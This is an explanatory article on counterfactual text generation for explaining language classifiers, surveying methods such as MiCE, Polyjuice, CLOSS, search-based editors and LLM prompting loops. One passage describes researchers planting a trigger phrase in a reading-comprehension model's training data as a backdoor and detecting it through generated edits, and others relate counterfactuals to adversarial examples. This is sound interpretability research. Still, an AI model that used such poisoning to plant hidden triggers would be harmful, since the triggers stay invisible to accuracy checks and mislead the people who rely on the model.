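# Counterfactual text generation for explaining language models in natural language inference, named entity recognition, dialogue and court judgments

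## What a counterfactual explanation of a text model is

A text classifier is a program that reads a piece of writing and gives it one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. A counterfactual explanation of a prediction is a copy of the text, edited as little as possible to make the same classifier give it a different label. The edit shows a change of wording that was enough to change the label. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, use such pairs of texts to find out what a model reacts to, because a neural network has far too many internal numbers for anyone to read.

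A counterfactual explanation of a text model answers the question "why this label and not that one?" People explain things in much the same way, by contrast with something that did not happen, and the explanation changes with the contrast. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, illustrate this with a quiz question, "where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?" The answer is the drawer rather than the bed because the pillow case is not in use, and the drawer rather than the laundry hamper because it is clean. Each reason corresponds to a small edit of the question. Deleting "not" makes the bed the right answer, and changing "clean" to "dirty" makes the hamper the right answer.

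Machine learning researchers took up the idea to explain decisions about people. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and says it would have approved the loan at £45,000. The applicant doesn't learn how the bank's model works, but can check the income figure, has grounds for a complaint and perhaps has an income to aim for. Wachter and her co-authors argued that the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, contained no binding right to an explanation, but proposed that companies could offer counterfactuals anyway. EU law has since moved towards such explanations. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned an Austrian phone operator that had refused a customer a €10-a-month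 contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, and that it could be appropriate to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

### The formal problem

Write x for the original text, f for the model whose prediction needs explaining (the explained model), and y′ for the label the edit should produce. The counterfactual c is the solution to:

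minimise dist(x, c) subject to f(c) = y′

Here dist is some measure of how much changed between x and c. The condition f(c) = y′ is all or nothing, which gives a search no hint of whether it is getting warmer. So researchers often replace it with a penalty and minimise a single sum:

dist(x, c) + λ · loss(f(c), y′)

The loss measures how far the model's output is from the target label, and λ is a positive number that weights this loss against the size of the edit. When λ is small, the best solution is to leave the text unchanged. As λ grows, a longer edit becomes worthwhile if it changes the label. Wachter and colleagues solve for c, raise λ, and repeat until the output is close enough to the target. The procedure resembles ordinary training, except that the optimiser adjusts the input while the model's weights stay fixed.

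Which counterfactual the search finds then depends on dist. Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal counterfactual as the "closest possible world" in which the outcome differs, a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis's account of statements like "if A had happened, B would have happened". *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) points out that Lewis admitted similarity between worlds was the weak spot of his theory. Counterfactual explanations have the same weakness, as one of Wachter and colleagues' experiments shows. A small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. With plain squared distance, the search kept making large changes to the grade average and left the exam score almost untouched, because grade averages span a narrower range of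 numbers. Dividing each difference by the usual spread of that feature fixed the problem.

### Why text is harder than tables

The law school experiment had a second problem, which is much worse in text. The table recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then kept the closer result. That works for one column with two possible values. In a sentence, every word position is a column of this kind, and its possible values are the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 450,000 ways to replace one word in a nine-word sentence and about 90 billion ways to replace two, not counting insertions or deletions.

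Most of those candidates are not sentences. A loan application is still ordinary after £30,000 is changed to £45,000, but "The plot was Tuesday" is not an ordinary review, and a classifier will label it anyway. A flip on such a text may only mean that the text is unlike anything in the model's training data. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 66 studies and reports that methods borrowed from tabular data proved ineffective and slow on text. Researchers turned instead to language models that write the replacement words. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) calls this writing model the generator to distinguish it from the explained model, though one model can do both jobs.

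Because the search is so large, practical methods also do not guarantee the smallest possible edit, which the formal problem requires. Ross and her co-authors acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that every part of an edit was needed, let alone that no shorter edit exists. In this literature, "minimal" therefore means short. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this weaker sense explicitly, defining one counterfactual as more minimal than another when it preserves more of the original input.

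### Four desired properties

Researchers generally want counterfactual text to score well on flip rate, minimality and fluency, each of which has several competing formulas. Flip rate, which many papers call validity, is the share of edits that move the explained model to the target label. Minimality is how little of the original the edit changed, and fluency is how naturally the result reads. These goals conflict. A generator that rewrote every negative review from scratch as a glowing one would score high on flip rate and fluency, but nobody could tell from its output which words had mattered to the model.

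Diversity is a property of a set of counterfactuals for the same input. Wachter and colleagues wanted several counterfactuals because a single one may depend on a fact that the applicant cannot change, when a different change would have worked as well. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes a standard method, which searches for several counterfactuals at once and adds to the penalty sum a term that shrinks as the average distance between them grows. For text, the benefit is mostly diagnostic, since two different edits can expose two different cues.

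### A worked example

Suppose a classifier scores a review by adding up a number for each word, and predicts positive if the total is above zero. In the review "The plot was dull but the acting was superb", "dull" scores −2.0, "superb" scores +1.5 and the other words score 0, so the total is −0.5 and the prediction is negative. The table shows the effect of four edits to the word "dull".

| Edit to "dull" | Score of the new word | Total | Prediction | How a reader might take the new text |
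|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with "slow" | −0.8 | +0.7 | Positive | Hardly more favourable |
| Replace with "tedious" | −1.9 | −0.4 | Negative | No more favourable |
| Replace with "gripping" | +1.2 | +2.7 | Positive | Clearly more favourable |
| Delete it | none | +1.5 | Positive | Not a sentence |

The change to "slow" is a good counterfactual explanation because it alters one word, reads naturally and flips the prediction. It also shows something a person would be unlikely to guess, that the model gives "dull" a much lower score than "slow", so the praise for the acting outweighs "slow" but not "dull". Because the scores are visible, we can locate the decision boundary (the line between inputs that get different labels) exactly. With "superb" in place, any substitute for "dull" that scores above −1.5 makes the prediction positive. The arithmetic of a neural network is not this easy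 to read, so an investigator has to locate the boundary by trying edits on either side of it.

In the row for "tedious", replacing "dull" leaves the prediction negative, so we can't conclude that the review was classified as negative because of the word "dull". In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) formally distinguish necessary reasons from sufficient ones. Part of an input is a necessary reason for a prediction if every way of changing that part, with the rest held fixed, changes the prediction. A sufficient reason, as they define it, is a new value, or set of values, that changes the prediction when substituted into the input. "Slow" is a sufficient reason for the flip, but "dull" is not a necessary reason for the original label. They show that nearly all existing methods produce sufficient reasons of this local kind, which apply to one input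 with the rest of it unchanged.

### When the prediction flips and the true label does not

The example shows the difference between a change in the model's prediction and a change in the true label, which is the label a competent human would give the text. People often confuse the two. Changing "dull" to "gripping" changes both. Changing it to "slow" changes the model's prediction, but most readers would think the review's verdict on the film is about the same.

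The same thing happens with real models. Ross and colleagues explained a neural classifier trained on IMDb film reviews. One review praised the characters and the "outstanding" acting and closed with a rating of 7/10. Their generator changed only the rating, to 4/10, and the prediction went from positive to negative although the praise remained. Ratings were among the words that the shortest edits replaced most disproportionately, so the classifier apparently relied on the rating when there was one and gave the rest of the review little weight.

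Researchers disagree about whether such an edit counts as a counterfactual. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) requires the true label of a counterfactual to differ from that of the original, and Wang, Qiu and colleagues say that ideally the human's label and the model's should change together. Freiesleben's wider definition sets no condition on the true label. His definition is more useful for explaining a model, because the stricter rule would exclude the change from 7/10 to 4/10, which taught the researchers more about their classifier than a sensible rewrite would have.

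The stricter rule is meant to keep counterfactual explanations apart from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. Freiesleben's loan applicant could learn that a higher salary would win approval. She could also discover that the bank's model approves people who list two more pets, and falsely add two to her form. The search problem is the same in both cases. Wachter and colleagues remarked that an adversarial change to an image is "a counterfactual by a different name", and Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally equivalent and differ in whether the altered features mean anything to a person. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods of each kind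 coincide, and put upper limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

Freiesleben replies with a thought experiment about a classifier that is always right. It has counterfactuals, because one can still find the nearest input to which it gives another label, but it has no adversarial examples, because it never gives a wrong label. This seems to settle that the definitions differ, even if one piece of software can produce both. An adversarial example must receive a wrong label, whereas a counterfactual edit can even correct a mistake. In an example from Ross and colleagues, a reading-comprehension model answered that a man called Mark had gone up in a friend's plane twice, when in the story he had gone up once. Their generator rewrote Mark's closing joke about "two trips", and the model switched to the right answer. The edit is not an attack, and it shows where the error came from.

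Some researchers now check separately whether an edit changes the model's prediction and whether it changes how a human would classify the content. For image classifiers, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) defines a "non-adversarial flip rate", which counts an edit only if it changes the predictions of both the explained model and a second classifier that stands in for a human judge.

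Style transfer rewrites a text in another style, for instance to make a rude message polite. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, it may replace the whole sentence, and it need not involve a model whose prediction anyone wants to explain. The two tasks are nearly the same when the "style" is sentiment and the edits must be small, and Wang, Qiu and colleagues include such work in their survey.

Counterfactual training data is easier to mistake for a counterfactual explanation, because the edited texts look the same. For *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label fitted, without making unnecessary changes. The workers did not consult a model. The researchers wanted to break accidental links between words and labels. Simple word-weighting classifiers,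 similar to the one above, had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. One trained on about 1,700 original reviews correctly labelled 80% of the original test reviews but 51% of the revised ones, no better than guessing. After training on both originals and revisions, it correctly labelled 84% of the original test reviews and 87% of the revised ones.

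Texts like these explain a model only after someone runs the model on them and checks which predictions flip. Ross and colleagues did this with another collection of human-edited reviews. In the 76 cases where the human edit also flipped their classifier's prediction, their own generator had changed only about 30% of the words that the people had changed. Evidently, different edits can flip the prediction for the same review, and the people had edited for meaning without seeing which cues the classifier used.

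### Feature attribution and the four tasks

The main alternative to counterfactual text is feature attribution, which scores each word or span of the original input by its influence on the prediction. For the toy classifier, the scores are −2.0 for "dull" and +1.5 for "superb", but for a neural network, other programs have to estimate them. Attribution doesn't produce new text, though many counterfactual generators use it to choose which words to replace.

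The difficulty of writing a counterfactual and what it can reveal depend on the task. In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In named entity recognition, a model labels the words that name things such as people, places and organisations, so one sentence can have many labels. In dialogue, a model labels a turn of a conversation or writes the next one, and a written reply has no fixed set of labels to switch between. In legal judgment prediction, a model uses the text of a case to predict the court's outcome, the charge or the applicable law.

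## Trained editors and search methods that rewrite the input

Most programs that write counterfactual explanations use one part to pick the words to change and another to supply replacements. The program then runs the explained model on each new text and keeps those that receive the target label. Researchers built the systems described here between 2020 and 2024, mostly to explain classifiers made by fine-tuning a small language model, BERT or RoBERTa, for a single task. Researchers now commonly ask a large language model for the whole edit, but the separate steps in the older systems make it easier to see where an edit goes wrong.

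### Picking the words and replacing them

The part that picks words takes the text, and usually some information from the model being explained, and returns a list of positions. For the review "The plot was dull but the acting was superb", it should return the position of "dull". Most systems choose these positions by feature attribution, on the assumption that the words that most influence the current label are the ones worth replacing.

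Replacing a word with a low importance score can still change a model's prediction. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) examined a model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. The model was 98.2% confident that "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" were duplicates. SHAP, a widely used attribution program that estimates importance by hiding words, gave "friend" in the second question a low score, yet changing it to "woman" flipped the prediction. An editor that replaced only high-scoring words would never have tried that change. Importance scores also cover only words already in the text, so an editor needs another way to make insertions.

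The replacing part takes text with gaps and returns complete text. The crudest option is to leave the gaps empty, which can produce ungrammatical text. *Generating Realistic Natural Language Counterfactuals* (Robeer, Bex and Feelders, 2021) gives the example "I loved how the police helped me solve my case". Deleting words until the predicted sentiment turns negative can leave "the police me solve my case". The changed prediction explains little because the remaining text is not a sentence.

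Masked infilling, in which a language model fills gaps in the text, gives better prose, but the new words often mean much the same as the ones removed because the model picks words that suit the surroundings. In a bad review, for example, it may replace "dull" with "slow" or "thin". The program therefore has to give the model the label that the new text should get, and the model must have learned what that label means.

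### MiCE

Ross and colleagues' system, MiCE (minimal contrastive editing), produced the film-rating and aeroplane examples in the previous section. Its generator is T5, a language model trained to fill gaps in text, which can put any number of words in each.

One method first trains T5 as an editor on the same texts used to train the model being explained. For each text, it computes a gradient, which measures how much a label's score would change if the numbers representing each token (a word or piece of a word) shifted slightly. It then blanks out the tokens with the largest effect, between 20% and 55% of the text. T5 receives the text's label followed by the text with these gaps, and learns to restore the missing words. It thus learns to associate the label "positive" with the kinds of words that fill the gaps in positive reviews.

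To write a counterfactual, the program puts the target label at the front instead, and T5 fills the gaps to match. The program uses a binary search to choose how much of the text to blank out. It starts at 27.5%, the middle of a range from 0 to 55%, and T5 writes 15 versions. The program then tries about 14% if any version flips the prediction, or about 41% if none does, and keeps halving the step for four levels. If a whole round produces no flip, it edits the three versions with the highest probability of the target label again, for at most three rounds.

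Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on three RoBERTa classifiers with accuracies between 84% and 96%. They always targeted the model's second most probable label, presumably the easiest to reach. They measured the size of an edit as the number of words inserted, deleted or substituted, divided by the length of the original text.

| Task | Flip rate | Size of edit | Fluency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 100% | 17.3% | 0.981 |
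| Newsgroup posts, 6 topics | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.968 |
| Reading comprehension, multiple choice | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.981 |

These figures are for an editor trained on the predictions of the model being explained, which doesn't require the original labels. Training on the true labels instead raised the flip rate in reading comprehension to 94.5% and made little difference elsewhere.

On film reviews, training the editor mostly makes the edits smaller and barely raises the flip rate. The trained editor flipped every prediction, but an off-the-shelf T5 with no training as an editor still flipped 99.5%, because the search tries so many versions. The untrained model's edits were twice as large, at 36% of the original length. An editor trained with labels but given no target label when writing needed edits of 33%. The choice of which words to mask matters more in reading comprehension, the harder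 task, where the flip rate fell from 91.5% to 79.9% when Ross and colleagues masked random spans instead of the highest-ranked ones.

The fluency ratio compares a language model's error in predicting the words of the edited text with its error on the original, and 1 means no difference. That language model was also a T5 of the same size, so the ratio may favour text written by T5. One edit in the appendix suggests this. To move a post about baseball and football stadiums into the "alt" category, which in this collection holds posts about atheism, MiCE repeatedly replaced "Giants" with "Atheists", so the post described the New York Football Atheists changing stadiums. The edit helps show what the classifier reacts to, but it doesn't read like something a person would write.

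Heavy masking also causes problems for the generator, T5, which was originally trained with 15% of each text missing. At higher shares, its output tended to become unusable after the 28th gap. When this happens, MiCE keeps the usable part, puts the original words back into the remaining gaps and starts again from that text.

Ross and colleagues also tested whether MiCE's edits would reveal a fault they had planted in the reading-comprehension model. In a tenth of its training data, they put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the right answer. The resulting model scored 84% on the test, the same as the model without the fault, so accuracy did not reveal the problem. But 17.2% of MiCE's edits for the faulty model contained the phrase. In one, the passage still stated that all of a man's children had gone to the university, but a new sentence beginning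 with the phrase made the model answer "three". Ross and colleagues did not report a matching rate for the model without the fault, which would have shown how often the editor inserts the phrase anyway. Even so, a tool that can only score or swap existing words could not have found this fault, because the phrase was absent from the text being explained.

### Filling the easiest gap first

Betti, Abrate and colleagues (2023), in *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals*, kept most of this plan in a system called RELITC and changed the order in which the gaps are filled. T5 fills them from left to right, so its early choices have to guess at what comes later. RELITC uses a BERT model with half as many parameters, which at each step gives every gap a probability for each word in the vocabulary. The program fills the gap with the lowest entropy, which is a measure of how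 spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

If one candidate word for a gap has a probability of 90% and another has 10%, the gap's entropy is about 0.47 bits. A gap with four equally likely words has an entropy of 2 bits, so the program fills it later, when more of the surrounding words are in place.

Betti and colleagues report that this order produced more fluent text than left-to-right filling, especially in long texts. Across four datasets, RELITC made fewer edits than MiCE, preserved more of the original content and took less time, with competitive fluency. RELITC works by substitution, so it is less suited than MiCE to finding a planted phrase.

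### Polyjuice

Polyjuice, a generator built by Wu and colleagues, does not use the model being explained when it writes. They trained GPT-2, an early language model that writes from left to right, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. Each pair is labelled with a control code, a word that names one of eight types of edit: negation, changing a quantity, swapping phrases around, replacing one word, replacing a short phrase, inserting, deleting or restructuring. The user supplies a sentence and can also choose a code and mark where the change should go. Given "It is great for kids" with a gap before "great", ordinary infilling models filled the gap with "also" or "fun and", while Polyjuice, given the negation code, filled it with "not".

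A separate filter discards an edit if GPT-2 assigns it a much lower probability than the original. Crowd workers judged 76% to 86% of the remaining edits likely to have been written by native speakers, depending on the dataset.

Like the human-edited reviews in the previous section, these texts explain a model only after someone has run it on them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* questions how well the texts can represent a model that is used only to filter them. Wu and colleagues respond by selecting among the edits after generating them, looking for cases where SHAP's scores suggested a large change in the prediction but it barely changed, or the reverse.

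Thirteen graduate students with experience of explaining models took part in a test of whether people learned anything new from such edits. They saw a pair of questions with the SHAP scores, tried about six edits of their own, and then predicted the model's response to further edits. They were wrong on 45% of the edits chosen to be surprising, which is close to chance. Experts could write edits that were nearly as surprising, but needed up to two hours for 20 examples. An editor that uses no information about the explained model can therefore still expose its behaviour if it writes enough varied candidates. It is poorly suited to reaching a particular label, because nothing steers its edits towards that label.

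*TIGTEC* (2023) raises a different objection, that Polyjuice has to learn from existing counterfactual pairs, which many classification tasks lack. This is only partly fair, because the pairs teach general kinds of edit. When Wu and colleagues left out the training data closest to their duplicate-question task, they still got usable edits for it.

### Edits made in a latent space

Words are hard to optimise because there is no word halfway between "dull" and "gripping". A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers (a vector), which can be changed in small steps. Several systems change the vectors in this space, called a latent space, and then turn the result back into words.

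In *Generate Your Counterfactuals*, Madaan, Padhi and colleagues (2021) steer GPT-2 by adjusting the vectors it stores to summarise the text so far. Their system, GYC, adjusts these vectors for each input and leaves GPT-2's weights unchanged. Working one word at a time, it first finds vectors that make GPT-2 reproduce the original sentence. It then shifts them further to maximise a weighted sum of three terms: the probability of the original text, a score for the desired condition, and a term that rewards variety. If the score comes from a neural classifier, GYC uses the classifier's gradient to decide how to shift the vectors. If it comes from a program that only reads finished text, GYC generates several samples and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

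On restaurant and business reviews, 70% of GYC's texts changed label, compared with 11% when BERT replaced one random word. On news topics, the rates were closer, at 43% and 38%. Madaan and colleagues counted label changes with a separately trained classifier, so the figures do not measure how well GYC explains the classifier that steered it. They present the texts mainly as test cases. The steering is also imprecise. When GYC was set to change the place name in "My friend lives in beautiful London", one version changed the city to Chicago, but another kept London and changed "beautiful" to "gorgeous".

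Robeer and colleagues train a generator to make the shift in a single step. Their CounterfactualGAN has one network that moves BERT's vectors for a sentence towards a target label, and a second that distinguishes real sentences from altered ones and predicts the explained model's output. The first network is trained to produce altered sentences that the second classifies as real and as having the target label. It must also be able to map the altered vectors back to the original sentence, which discourages needless changes. Because the second network learns to copy the explained model from its outputs, the system needs no access to the model's internals. But the generator is then trained to change the copy's prediction, which may differ from the explained model's, so the system generates several candidates and uses the explained model to pick the one closest to the target.

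Robeer and colleagues tested CounterfactualGAN on three models for each of three tasks, measuring how well the explained model's output matched the requested one. It did best in six of the nine combinations. For a BERT sentiment classifier it scored 0.90 out of 1, against 0.65 for the best alternative. English speakers also preferred its sentences to those of every rival method. But the researchers wanted changes that people would notice, and treated a greater difference in meaning from the original as better. In one of their examples, "a blond woman" became "a big man". The new sentence reads well and flips the prediction, but readers can't tell which of the two changes flipped it.

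Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, use the latent space only to get ideas for words. Their system, CLOSS, starts from the vectors E of the original tokens and looks for altered vectors E′ that minimise:

loss(M(E′), y′) + Σ |e′ⱼ − eⱼ|

M is the explained model and y′ is the target label. The second term adds up how far each token's vector has moved, and this form of penalty tends to leave most vectors unchanged. The optimisation takes 30 steps. After each step, a language model takes the vectors as input and outputs a word for every position, so each position has 30 possible substitutes by the end.

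CLOSS then has to choose which substitutions to combine, since some work only alongside others. It uses a simplified version of the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of what a player adds to a team. In this version, all combinations have the same size, and the value of a substitution is the average effect of the combinations that include it minus the average effect of those that do not. Suppose there are three substitutions, A, B and C, and that making A and B together raises the probability of the target label by 0.6, A and C by 0.1, and B and C by 0.2. Then the value of A is (0.6 + 0.1)/2 − 0.2 = 0.15, that of B is 0.30 and that of C is −0.45, so the search tries B first, then A. In practice, CLOSS estimates the values from a sample of combinations, and it never changes more than 15% of the tokens.

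For short film reviews and a RoBERTa classifier, CLOSS failed on 4.2% of texts and changed 3.1% of the tokens in the rest. Without the Shapley values, it failed on 9.4% and changed 5.7%. Pope and Fern also tested methods designed to fool classifiers, after removing those methods' rules for preserving a text's meaning. BERT-Attack came closest to CLOSS, failing on 6.3% and changing 4.4%. CLOSS often altered one or two sentiment words and left the rest of the review consistent with the old label, which suggests that the classifier was not using most of the text. CLOSS cannot insert or delete tokens, and it sometimes turned a word into a non-word, apparently in place of deleting it.

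### When no sentence results

CLOSS could stop after its first stage, since the altered vectors E′ already push the explained model towards the other label. These vectors are a counterfactual representation, an edit to the model's internal numbers with no corresponding text. Stopping there would avoid the awkward search over words. Ross and colleagues mention earlier work by Jacovi and colleagues that gives contrastive explanations as latent representations, and argue that edits to text are easier to interpret.

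Nobody can assign a true label to a vector, so nobody can judge whether the change in prediction was reasonable. The vector may also not correspond to any possible sentence. Pope and Fern saw a mild form of this second problem. When they skipped the optimisation and took suggestions from the original vectors, the text was more natural, with a perplexity of 63 instead of 72 (lower is better), but failures rose from 4.2% to 7.3%. They suggest that optimising the vectors can move them outside what the language model has seen.

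The numbers in a vector also don't mean the same thing in another model, whereas a sentence can be given to any model or person. Training BERT as a classifier changed what its vectors represented, so Pope and Fern had to retrain the part of the language model that turns vectors into words. Without retraining, the failure rate for the BERT classifier on film reviews rose from 4.1% to 7.5%.

### Searching one change at a time

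Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-Based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, use a search that starts from the text to be explained, makes one small change at each step, and ends at any text that the explained model places in the target class. The available changes include deleting a word, inserting one, filling a gap with a BERT-style model trained on texts of the target class, and taking a word from a bank of ten that are unusually common in that class. GPT-2 screens out changes that make the text much less natural.

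The program decides which text to work on next with a variant of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. It picks the text with the lowest value of:

(1 − w) · g + w · h

Here g is the distance from the original, and h is how far the target label's probability falls short of the threshold, as a fraction of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. Text A has 10% of its words changed and a probability of 0.2, so g is 0.1 and h is 0.6. Text B has 30% changed and a probability of 0.45, so g is 0.3 and h is 0.1. The search begins with w = 1, which ignores distance, and B ranks first. The program then repeats the search, halving w each time. At w = 0.25, A ranks first because its score of 0.225 is lower than B's 0.25. The early passes find a counterfactual quickly, and the later ones look for a closer one for as long as the user allows.

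The method always returns an answer because it stores the nearest training text that already has the target label before it starts. This fallback is nearly worthless as an explanation, because someone else's positive restaurant review doesn't show which words led the model to classify this one as negative.

The fallback also complicates the comparison with other systems. Gilo and Markovitch gave Polyjuice ten attempts per sentence and used the stored text whenever none was both valid and closer to the original. On single-sentence business reviews, the average edit was 69% of the original length for Polyjuice and 15% for their search. Much of that gap probably comes from unrelated fallback sentences, since Polyjuice was not given a target label. MiCE was a closer match. It made smaller edits than the search on two of four sentiment datasets (27% against 56% on business reviews, for instance).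 The search made smaller edits on one, and the difference on the fourth was not statistically significant. The search's output was closer to the original in meaning and grammatical structure on all four.

### Gradients or queries

The systems differ in how much access they need to the model they explain. Systems that use gradients need the model's internal weights, and the model must be a neural network or something similarly smooth. Other systems only query the model by submitting text and reading the answer, which is usually all an outsider can do with a company's model.

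| System | Needs from the explained model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| MiCE | Gradients | About 15 seconds per film review; up to 180 candidate texts per round |
| CLOSS | Gradients | About 560 queries per short film review |
| RELITC | Gradients or outputs | Training an editor for each dataset |
| GYC | Gradients, or a score for finished text | A new optimisation for every input, expensive for long sentences |
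| CounterfactualGAN | Outputs | Training on the model's outputs for a whole dataset, then one pass per text |
| Gilo and Markovitch's search | Label probabilities | 2,000 language-model calls per text in the main experiments |
| Polyjuice | Outputs, for selection only | About eight hours of training, once |

Gradients reduce the work of choosing which words to change. One backward pass scores every token at once, whereas hiding each token in turn takes one query per token, or about 230 for a typical film review. But most of the computation goes into generating and checking new texts. A later round of MiCE needs only 3 backward passes, but it also needs 180 new texts and 180 checks of the prediction. Even with full access to the model, CLOSS made about twice as many queries as the version of BERT-Attack that it beat, which uses queries alone.

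Giving up gradients may reduce quality only slightly. In a small experiment, Betti and colleagues got comparable results from RELITC whether it ranked words by gradients or with SHAP, which needs only the model's outputs. Gilo and Markovitch ran most of their tests on a random forest, a classifier that has no gradients. Systems that train on the explained model's outputs, however, may need a new generator for a new version of the model.

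### Explaining one black box with another

All of these systems except the simplest use one neural network to explain another. Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2023), in *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box With Another Black Box?*, think that this is often a mistake. They divide methods into transparent ones, which add, remove or replace words directly, and opaque ones, which work in a latent space:

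z = g⁻¹(g(x) + ε)

The function g turns the text x into a vector, ε is the change to that vector, and g⁻¹ turns the changed vector back into the text z. A reader cannot follow ε the way they can follow the replacement of "good" with "poor".

To compare opaque and transparent methods fairly, Delaunay and colleagues built two methods that swap words. Growing Net looks up each word in WordNet, a dictionary that links words by meaning, and collects synonyms, antonyms, and broader and narrower terms. It makes 2,000 copies of the text and replaces one random word in each. If no copy flips the prediction, it replaces two words in each copy, then three, and so on. Growing Language does the same with words whose vectors are similar. Delaunay and colleagues tested both against methods ranging from transparent to opaque on spam detection, fake news detection and sentiment analysis. The opaque methods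 brought no significant gain in performance, and the two new methods outperformed them. A small step in latent space often changed the wording so much that the counterfactual no longer resembled the original.

The result is good evidence against working in latent space by default, at least for tasks where a few words determine the label. It is weaker evidence that opaque generators produce bad explanations, because anyone can run the explained model on both texts and confirm that the label flips. If changing "7/10" to "4/10" makes the model label a review negative, that is true whether T5 or a dictionary proposed the change.

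Edit size does not follow this division in the other systems either. CLOSS optimises in latent space but makes very small edits, because it makes its final selection among actual words and limits how many it changes. CounterfactualGAN decodes a whole altered sentence and makes large edits, as its designers wanted. The size of the edit therefore seems to depend more on where the program makes its final choice and what it rewards than on whether it uses a latent space. The labels are also debatable. Delaunay and colleagues class MiCE as partially transparent and Polyjuice as partially opaque, though both use a neural language model to fill gaps in a text.

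Word-swapping methods are also limited because they cannot add phrases. Growing Net can replace "dull" with a related adjective, but it could not have inserted the phrase that revealed the fault in Ross and colleagues' model.

The objection is strongest against conclusions drawn from many edits at once. If a generator keeps inserting "awful" to make reviews negative, the cause may be the classifier's sensitivity to the word or the generator's tendency to produce it. Wu and colleagues found that Polyjuice was slightly more likely to write negative words than positive ones in some contexts. And when a generator finds no edit that flips a prediction, the classifier may be robust, or the generator may never have tried the words that would have flipped it. With Growing Net, one can at least list the words it could try.

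## Prompting large language models to write counterfactuals

The editors and search methods of the previous section need training or custom code, but a large language model (LLM) that follows instructions needs only a prompt. A program sends it the text with a request for a small edit that would change the label, then runs the explained model on the reply. The LLM only generates the edits, and the explained model is a separate classifier, usually BERT. A model that explains its own predictions raises different problems. Most of the experiments below come from a group around Qianli Wang at the Technische Universität Berlin, so they use similar tests and have some of the same gaps.

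### What goes into the prompt

In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show the prompt they used to change the topic of a sentence. It lists the seven topics the classifier can choose from, gives the sentence and the classifier's prediction, names the target topic and forbids unnecessary changes. It also includes a worked example, which moves "The athlete set a new record in the marathon" from sports to health in three steps. The first step is to identify the words that determine the topic, such as "athlete" and "marathon", the second is to find replacements, and the third is to put them into the sentence, giving "The patient showed improvement in the rehabilitation".

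The prompt must include the explained model's prediction, even if it is wrong, because the edit is meant to change that prediction. The target label specifies what the new prediction should be, which matters when there are more than two labels. The ban on unnecessary changes discourages the LLM from writing a new text, but the worked example encourages it to do so, since it replaces every content word and keeps little more than "the" and "in".

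Label definitions are often the least detailed part of the prompt. The topic prompt gives only the labels' names, which is probably enough for "sports". But AG News, a news dataset that many of these studies use, has a category called "World", and an LLM can't infer from the name alone which articles the classifier has learned to put there. Wang, Wang and Feldhus, who built iFlip, add a short hint about the task to their prompt.

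### Why one attempt often fails

The simplest version of FIZLE, an earlier method, sends an LLM one direct request for a minimal edit. With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, its edits changed BERT's prediction for 92% of film reviews but only 42% of AG News articles. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that LLMs struggle more with complex tasks, such as identifying how two named things are related.

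The failed edits usually read well. They fail because the LLM has learned what a sports article looks like to people but has no information about the cues BERT uses. One article, headed "IBM Claims Computing Crown", reported that IBM had built the world's fastest supercomputer. In FIZLE's version, headed "IBM Claims Tennis Crown", the "tennis giant" had the world's fastest serve. BERT still labelled it science and technology, perhaps because of the company's name. In another case, an LLM turned a Senate bill on corporate tax into one on research funding, and BERT kept the label "business". These failures show which words were not enough to change the label.

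Some generators also edit too timidly. Qwen3-32B's direct edits of news articles stayed very close to the originals and flipped only 16% of predictions.

### iFlip's loop

iFlip tells the generator that an edit has failed and asks for another. The loop has three steps:

1. The explained model labels the original text. The program picks a different label as the target, and the generator writes a first version.
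2. The explained model labels the new version. If it gives the target label, the program stops and returns that version.
3. Otherwise, the generator receives the original, the failed version, both labels and some feedback, and writes another version. The program goes back to step 2, for at most five rewrites.

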